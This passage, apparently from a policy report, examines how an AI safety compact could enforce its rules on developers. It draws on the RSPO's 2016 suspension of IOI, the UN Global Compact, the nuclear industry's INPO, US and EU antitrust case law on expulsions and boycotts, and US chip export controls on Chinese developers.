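Two environmental groups reported in 2010 that IOI was breaking its promises. Aidenvironment, an Amsterdam consultancy, later based a formal complaint on their report, according to Sustainable Brands' *Unilever, Kellogg, Mars Drop Major Palm Oil Supplier*. RSPO (2016) dates the complaint to 3 April 2015. It concerned three IOI subsidiaries with plantations in Indonesian Borneo, where investigators using satellite images and site visits found that IOI had failed to protect forest and peatland. After nearly a year of correspondence, the RSPO's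 complaints panel decided on 14 March 2016 to suspend the entire group's certificates from 1 April.

One senior IOI manager reportedly expected the suspension to do little harm. The company would lose the premium on certified oil, which came to less than 0.5 percent of its revenue, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Opening shots in a palm oil war*. But Aidenvironment (2016) counted at least ten significant buyers that had suspended their contracts in full or in part by 7 April, though as the complainant it had an interest in showing that IOI's suspension was working. RepRisk's *All case studies* names Unilever, Nestlé, Mars, Kellogg, Procter & Gamble, Hershey's, Colgate-Palmolive and Johnson & Johnson among the companies that said they would stop trading with IOI.

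IOI's share price fell by about 7 percent after the announcement of its suspension, though other market factors may have contributed. On 10 May, the rating agency Moody's put IOI's credit rating on review for a downgrade, according to RepRisk's *Case Study IOI Group*.

IOI sued the roundtable in Zurich that month, arguing that the penalty was out of proportion to the complaint. It said the suspension had caused "significant disruption" to its business in Europe and America, according to The Sun's *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create*. A Greenpeace spokesperson quoted in Eco-Business' *NGOs call for mass boycott of palm oil giant IOI* said the lawsuit had driven away still more customers. IOI dropped the case in June and promised to adopt a stricter standard that the roundtable was introducing.

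When it was suspended, IOI said in a statement, reproduced in FoodIngredientsFirst's *IOI Group Suspended From RSPO for Violation of Palm Oil Sourcing Standards*, that the suspension would last at least until the roundtable had accepted its action plan and other experts had reviewed its assessments of which land was too valuable to clear. RSPO's *Update on the Status of IOI Group's Certification* (2016) announced that IOI had met the conditions and would get its certificates back on 8 August, just over four months after losing them.

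### Why buyers acted so quickly

Many of the buyers already had rules about whom they would buy from. Unilever, which had updated its palm oil policy only the month before, said that the suspension "puts IOI in breach of our policy". Its managers could rely on the roundtable's judgement instead of studying satellite images of Borneo or deciding for themselves whether Aidenvironment was right. If they had kept IOI as a supplier, they would have had to explain why Unilever was ignoring its own rules.

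Buyers could also switch suppliers fairly easily, because one company's palm oil is much like another's. The IOI manager had estimated V in the earlier formula as the premium on certified oil, but the true figure included the value of every contract whose buyer insisted on a supplier in good standing.

The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King, who studied Responsible Care, later concluded that effective schemes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. IOI's case is an example of discipline by campaign groups, which had collected the evidence and spent the spring pressing the remaining customers to leave.

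Progress on the ground was slower, because restoring drained peatland takes years. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia* reports that the roundtable lifted IOI's suspension on the basis of a plan and some early progress, and that environmental groups disapproved. The roundtable readmitted IOI before inspecting its plantations, whereas FATF kept South Africa on its grey list until its slower reforms were well under way. RSPO (2016) explained that independent experts had finished checking the plantations on 11 September and that it could still reimpose the suspension.

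This was also IOI's second suspension in five years, so the earlier one had not fixed the problem. The pressure came largely from Western brands that sell soap and chocolate to the public. Much of the world's palm oil goes to India, China and Indonesia, where most buyers do not ask for certificates. A producer that sold mainly to them could have managed without certification more easily than IOI.

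Large customers of AI companies could adopt purchasing rules like Unilever's. A bank or hospital group might decide in advance to buy models only from developers in good standing with a safety compact. The rule would barely limit customers' choices while every major developer was a member, and it would take effect automatically if the compact suspended one. Customers would be more reluctant to follow the rule if the suspended developer had the best model, since AI models are less interchangeable than palm oil.

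Companies whose products run on a suspended developer's model would need time to switch. When the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) suspended IOI Group's certification, it received so many questions from IOI, its supplier and its competitors that it had to publish detailed guidance, including on oil already in tanks or on its way to customers. RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* describes the aim as limiting unintended harm to others in the supply chain. Companies that depend on a suspended AI developer would have similar questions, and an AI compact would do well to answer them before it suspends anyone.

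### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact has removed far more companies than any of these schemes. Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, launched it in 2000. Member companies promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress every year. If a company misses the deadline, the Compact publicly marks it as "non-communicating", a mild form of grey-listing. If the company still doesn't report for another year, the Compact expels it. By 2012 the Compact had expelled more than 3,000 companies for failing to report, and it has removed thousands more since.

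Nearly all the companies expelled from the Compact were removed for failing to file a report, whatever their conduct. A small manufacturer with a good record can be expelled because nobody there had time to write one. The Compact does not verify the reports' claims, so a company that treats its workers badly can stay in by describing its labour policy every year. Many of the expelled companies are small firms that few investors or shoppers have heard of.

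In the formula, p was close to 1 for failing to report and close to 0 for breaking the principles. The White House Accord's first deadlines could produce the same pattern. A compact that punishes only missed deadlines will mostly get companies to meet deadlines, whether or not they follow its principles.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts heavy pressure on a bad performer long before it considers expulsion. American nuclear power companies set it up in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

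INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators for around two weeks and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grade, reasoning that staff will speak more openly to inspectors if their answers will not be reported in the press.

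A poor grade leads to pressure from several directions:

- **Other chief executives.** INPO tells the heads of the member companies how the plants compare at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know it, and who could suffer for it. Another serious accident might turn the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law makes all operators contribute to the compensation if the damage exceeds the responsible company's own insurance.
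- **The insurer.** The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums and requires its customers to be INPO members. Operators must by law carry about $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. A company that INPO expelled would have to find that cover elsewhere or stop running its plant.
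- **The company's board.** If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can take its complaint to the directors.
- **The regulator.** INPO can tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, what it has found. King and Lenox, writing in 2000, reported that it had chosen to do this only twice, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

Problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this system in 1987. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, had repeatedly promised to do better, but not enough had changed. In March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. It investigated, and on 31 March it ordered the company to shut down both working reactors.

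Philadelphia Electric drew up a plan to reorganise its nuclear staff, but INPO thought the plan did not address the real problem, the company's senior management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company and called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The criticism soon became public. Within months both the president and the chairman of Philadelphia Electric had left. The commission let the reactors restart in 1989, under new managers.

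INPO forced out the leaders of a large company without expelling it, and the plant stayed under inspection throughout. But the letter was so effective because the reactors were already shut. The company was earning nothing from them, had to buy replacement electricity, and needed the commission's permission to restart. Years of private criticism before the shutdown had achieved much less. Secrecy encouraged plant staff to be frank, but it also kept customers and neighbours from learning how badly Peach Bottom was run.

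Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO had the commission behind it, and it had few members. Most of them were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so they hardly competed with one another, and a company could spend an extra month on safety without losing its customers to a neighboring utility.

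There are even fewer AI developers than utilities, so their chief executives could easily meet once a year to compare the private findings of embedded evaluators. But AI developers compete much harder than the utilities did and may be unwilling to show rivals where they are weak. In the United States, no law requires them to insure against a catastrophe and no agency licenses their models, so they also face no pressure from insurers or a licensing agency. A law requiring such insurance would give insurers a reason to ask for the evaluators' findings and to charge careless developers more. In Europe, the Commission can already order a dangerous model off the market, so evaluators there could report problems to it.

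## Antitrust limits on expelling a competitor

The AI developers that would vote to expel a member also compete with it for customers. American antitrust law restrains companies from colluding or monopolising, and courts are suspicious of joint action against a rival. Fear of antitrust law was one reason the chemical manufacturers never expelled anyone from Responsible Care. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, AI companies could probably remove a competitor from a list of signatories, but they probably could not agree to cut off its chips or cloud services, which would hurt it more.

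### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If three bakers agree on the price of bread, a court will condemn the agreement without asking whether the price was fair. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output the same way.

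Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. If the bakers share a delivery van, a court will look at how much of the town's bread they sell and what the van saves. The person suing has to show harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing a benefit, such as a cheaper or better product, but they lose if a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test strongly affects the outcome.

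Both tests require an agreement. A company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with, so Unilever was free to drop IOI, and a hospital would be free to drop a suspended AI developer.

### Four decisions on exclusion

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was an association of dressmakers and textile firms that wanted to stop cheaper rivals from copying its members' designs, which neither patent nor copyright law protected. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, which were "red-carded." The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined any that sold to a red-carded shop. Guild members made more than 60 percent of the country's more expensive dresses, so losing them as suppliers was a serious loss for a shop.

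In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the Guild's boycott of retailers that sold copied designs. The Guild argued that copying was wrong, but the Court held that this would not justify a boycott even if every state had made copying illegal. The Court also objected to the Guild's tribunals, which made it "an extra-governmental agency" that tried and punished offenders. An AI compact with inspectors, a disciplinary panel and a list of companies to avoid would closely resemble the Guild's system.

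In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop claimed that a department store chain with a branch next door had persuaded ten manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, and their distributors to stop selling to the shop or to sell to it only on bad terms. The defendants pointed out that shoppers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence to a group boycott, even when the victim was "just one merchant" whose ruin would barely affect the economy.

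*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) was decided on procedure. Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, had never been a member of the exchange, although the case is sometimes described as one about expulsion. His firms relied on private telephone lines to the exchange's members for prices and trades. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. The Court said that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. A 1934 law gave the exchange the job of policing its members, but that could excuse only what was necessary for the law to work. Secret decisions were not necessary, so the exchange lost for failing to give Silver notice, reasons and a hearing.

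*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is the closest of the four to an ordinary expulsion. A wholesale cooperative owned by about a hundred office-supply shops expelled Pacific Stationery in 1978 without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the warehouse at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, which had been about $10,000 that year. The Court held that a cooperative needs rules and must be able to enforce them, so courts should normally judge an expulsion by its effects. An expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition".

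The Court also held that *Silver* does not make an expulsion illegal under antitrust law just because there was no hearing. The stock exchange had owed Silver a hearing because it was relying on a special exemption, and the stationers were not. Holding a hearing does not make a boycott legal either, as the dressmakers' case had shown.

State law may still require a fair procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, whose supreme court ruled on a similar question in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000). An insurer had dropped a doctor from its preferred-provider list under a contract that let it do so without giving a reason. The court held that he was entitled to a fair chance to respond if the insurer was powerful enough that removing him would significantly damage his practice. Judges developed this rule to protect individuals' livelihoods and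 might not extend it to a trillion-dollar company, but an expelled developer would still invoke it. Giving an expelled member notice, reasons and a hearing avoids that argument and creates a record showing that the other members acted because of the breach and not to get rid of a competitor.

### Removal from a list of signatories

If the White House Accord's signatories expelled a member, a court would probably follow *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* and judge the expulsion by its effects. Unlike the hundred stationers in that case, the signatories have market power. But a developer can compete without signing, as Microsoft and Amazon do, so an expelled company would struggle to prove much harm.

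Banks, insurers and government departments could each lawfully decide on their own to require membership. If any of these groups began to do so, a court would see membership as something a developer needs and would examine an expulsion more closely.

The legal risk also depends on how the members announce the expulsion. They can safely publish an accurate statement that a company has left the list and why. If they jointly urge customers to stop buying from the company, they are doing what the dressmakers did with their red cards and what the Enhanced Games accused World Aquatics of doing. Something like grey-listing therefore carries much less legal risk for competitors than blacklisting.

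### Loss of shared safety information

A 2015 law already allows companies to share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, though political objections had held up its long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the law protects sharing, and a company that has lost access to shared information would be complaining about a refusal to share.

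Several leading developers exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum. An August 2026 article in Just Security pointed out that neither SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, nor any startup is a member. SpaceXAI has built leading models anyway, so the information does not seem essential to competing, which makes an expulsion from the Forum easier to defend in court.

If members knew of an attack that could disable an expelled rival's model and did not warn it, the rival could plausibly argue that they had withheld information it needed. A compact can avoid this by sending urgent warnings to everyone and excluding expelled companies only from other benefits, such as technical meetings and early drafts of standards.

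### Refusal to supply chips or cloud services

Training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips, which a developer must either own or rent from a cloud company. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, signed the White House Accord. So did Google, which sells cloud services to some of its competitors. If the signatories agreed not to supply a member that broke the rules, the facts would resemble *Klor's*, except that the suppliers would be even harder to replace.

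*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is a closer parallel to a voluntary AI agreement because it involved a safety standard. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It twice refused the seal to a company that made a new kind of burner. The company alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas utilities would not supply gas to any customer who used the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the company's illegal boycott claim to go ahead.

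The suppliers would have a better chance in court if no competitors had agreed with each other. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court said that the strict rule on boycotts applies only to agreements between direct competitors. A deal between one developer and one chipmaker would therefore be judged under the more lenient rule of reason, but a compact by its nature includes several competitors.

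Safety would probably not be an acceptable defense for expelling a competitor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, and that a private group could not decide otherwise for its own industry.

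### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, reached a similar conclusion about agreements to pause AI development. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop making and releasing products.

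To show that the risk depends on the design, Felstead used a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has found a way to make them safe. The scheme comes in several versions:

- **Each developer decides for itself whether to pause.** This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement. It also gives nobody much assurance that the others will stop.
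- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- **The developers sign a formal agreement with one another.** A court could treat this as a plain restriction of output, illegal in itself.

Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause hold, but Felstead argues that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The dressmakers' case supports him, because the Court described the Guild's shoppers, audits and fines as parts of the offence. In the earlier formula, a compact raises p by inspecting its members and V by making membership more valuable, and both steps strengthen the case against it.

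Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any such ruling. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, customers can join together in class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

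### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies made the agreement largely in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's proposals. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. Reportedly, no court had ruled on the claim by early December.

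The subscribers' main difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. The four executives praised a general idea but did not publicly settle who would slow down or by how much. A signed compact with a timetable and penalties would supply the missing proof.

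The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law also allows competitors to jointly ask the government for measures that would hurt a rival, as the Supreme Court has held since a 1961 case about railways that lobbied against trucking companies.

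### A waiver or guidance

Amodei expected this problem. In his essay he suggested that the government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety.

Both can be right because they were talking about different steps. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but a limit on the pace of development needs its competitors' agreement. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Even the waiver Amodei described would cover only conversations, so it would not protect companies that punished a competitor.

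Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was describing the companies' approach as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the approach a ruse.

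The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. The specialists were less favourable to an exemption than to the safety work itself. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the companies' incentives were so poor that the government should simply regulate them.

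Several panellists were confident that the rule of reason could separate real safety work from collusion. That seems right for shared testing standards, but a court might not apply the rule of reason to an agreed slowdown or a boycott. One panellist also objected that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Just Security noted that these reviews often take months. The letter does not bind anyone else, so the subscribers could have sued even if Amodei had held one. The two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines might influence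 judges, but only Congress can stop private plaintiffs from suing under federal law.

### What a law or a government order would change

Senators sought to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026). In July 2026 the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced a separate bill with support from Google. Schiff's office (2026) presented it mainly as a way for developers to work together against foreign rivals that copy their models, but the bill's text is broader.

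The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two antitrust exemptions. The first allows companies to share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It expressly does not permit boycotts, so it would not protect a group that cut off an expelled member. The second allows companies to agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, provided they first notify the Justice Department in writing. The boycott clause does not apply to this second exemption, so companies might argue that refusing cloud services to a company that breaks the agreement is a way of limiting dangerous training.

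The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. A group that gains customers whenever it shuts out a rival would have trouble convincing a judge. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk from AI.

If a law gave a compact the power to discipline its members, the compact would be in the same position as the stock exchange in *Silver*. Its members would have some protection from antitrust suits but would probably have to give the accused notice, reasons and a hearing.

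The legal problem largely disappears if the government makes the decision. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding rule to stop development are not conspiring with one another. Three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under such a law, the members of a compact could report a breach to the regulator and let it impose the penalty, much as the nuclear operators' institute could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

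Informal government approval does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high and later argued that federal officials had known about it and encouraged them. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials could not grant immunity by knowing of a scheme or tacitly approving it. If Trump's task force privately urged the accord's signatories to stop dealing with one member, those that agreed could still be sued.

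### European competition law

European Union rules differ but lead to similar results. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or effect, and regulators generally put collective boycotts in the stricter "object" category. Companies can still defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Procedure matters more than it does under the Sherman Act. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against the International Skating Union, which had threatened speed skaters with long bans for entering events it had not authorised. The court objected that the union's power to authorise events and punish skaters was not subject to transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. An AI compact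 operating in Europe would need to publish its grounds for expulsion in advance and apply them equally to every member. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaching Article 101.

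## Denying chips and markets to AI developers

A government can cut off an AI developer's chips, but AI companies probably cannot lawfully agree to do this to a rival. Nvidia signed the White House Accord without promising to withhold chips from anyone. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers since 2022, and in 2026 the Pentagon barred an American developer, Anthropic, from its supply chain. Neither measure punished a company for breaking a safety agreement, but they are the closest thing to a test of exclusion in AI, since no AI compact is known to have expelled a member.

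### Why chips are worth withholding

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and very few companies can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafts proposals for AI treaties, describes who controls each step of making the chips.

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing the chips | American companies, mostly Nvidia |
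| Making the processors | TSMC of Taiwan, in a couple of plants |
| Building the machines that print the smallest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares denying chips to AI developers with restricting nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Pakistan could turn to China for reactors that other suppliers would not sell it, but a developer that Nvidia and TSMC both refused would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

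Chips are also hard to stockpile because they become outdated within a few years, sometimes within months, so a developer has to keep buying them to stay at the frontier. Uranium, by contrast, keeps indefinitely, and India protected itself against a future cut-off by negotiating for the right to store it. Chip controls also need not affect ordinary electronics, because fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

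A narrow supply chain also makes violations easier to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect inspectors to do better by tracking chips from the factory than by searching for secret data centres. Control over chips therefore raises both V, the value of staying in good standing, and p, the chance of getting caught, in the earlier formula.

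Better algorithms gradually weaken the effect of withholding chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later put the yearly factor at about six. Withholding chips can still keep a developer behind its rivals for a long time, because the rivals also benefit from better algorithms, but it is much less able to keep the developer below a fixed level of danger.

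### The controls on Chinese developers

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed just under the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and agreed in December to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

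These rules depend on the chip and its destination, while the Entity List restricts sales to named companies. An American supplier needs a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, and the government usually refuses one. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments eight months earlier. The decision did not depend on whether Zhipu was keeping those commitments. The company has continued to release competitive models since it was listed.

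A committee of several government departments runs the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so any department can block a removal. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, any member can block a penalty.

A grey-listed country leaves the list once it has carried out the plan it was given. Chinese developers cannot regain access to the best chips in a similar way, by testing their models more carefully or admitting inspectors, because the American government objects to China's military and technological strength. The controls can therefore provide evidence about how much chip denial hurts a developer, but almost none about whether the threat of it would make a developer follow safety rules.

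### American policy in late 2026

American policy loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, began judging applications to sell Nvidia H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

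A BIS spokesperson said in a statement that the January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants. But three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Approved chip sales do not always take place. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them although it still had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

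Chinese companies could also rent American chips they could not buy, using them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, which BIS (2026) describes as bringing remote access into line with physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

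The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those countries would pass chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

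The United States took four years to close off the option of renting restricted chips through cloud services. An AI compact that withheld chips from an expelled member would need to cover cloud services from the first day, or the member would rent chips from somebody else.

### How much the controls have hurt

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 percent. The true gap may be smaller, because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and Chinese companies had become more secretive about theirs.

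The gap between Chinese and American models is narrower. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American companies paused.

Chinese developers were already behind in 2022, so the controls did not cause all of the half-year lag. Nobody can observe how these developers would have done with unlimited chips. The lag may also understate how much the controls hurt them, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and from the outputs of their models. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve, and comparing its best model with a rival's doesn't measure this effect.

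Smuggling has weakened the effect of chip restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know so little about the smuggling. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, PBS News reported.

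Supporters of the controls can quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. China's own production has not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The United States later approved the sale of more than four times that number of H200-class chips to Chinese customers, and the suppliers had asked to sell far more. This demand suggests that Chinese companies lacked a good domestic substitute.

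Huang has long argued that the controls helped China build a separate supply chain. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that local companies had taken the business. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but China's government has behaved as if it agreed. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume, which left more customers for Huawei. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, so the controls did not start this effort, but they gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse chips while local makers improved.

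DeepSeek's experience supports both accounts. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of the less capable chips that Nvidia had made for China, and its engineers worked around the chips' slower connections. Because of the shortage, DeepSeek had to spend more time and effort, but it also learned to get more out of the chips it had.

The two views are compatible, because the controls do damage before a substitute is available. They have kept Chinese developers short of chips for four years without stopping them, and China's chipmakers grow stronger each year that the controls last. A compact that could withhold chips would therefore do better with a suspension of a year or two than with permanent expulsion. A suspended developer would fall behind before anyone could build it an alternative, and it would have a reason to wait for the suspension to end. In the formula,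 a longer T eventually reduces V.

### China's own restrictions

A large excluded country can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, China agreed to suspend the controls for a year.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters of the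 listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft would do little immediate harm to American developers, which do not depend on Chinese models. It matters more to countries that buy from both the United States and China. If China held back its best future models, a country that joined an American-led ban on China could lose access to them, and would weigh that loss before joining.

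### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

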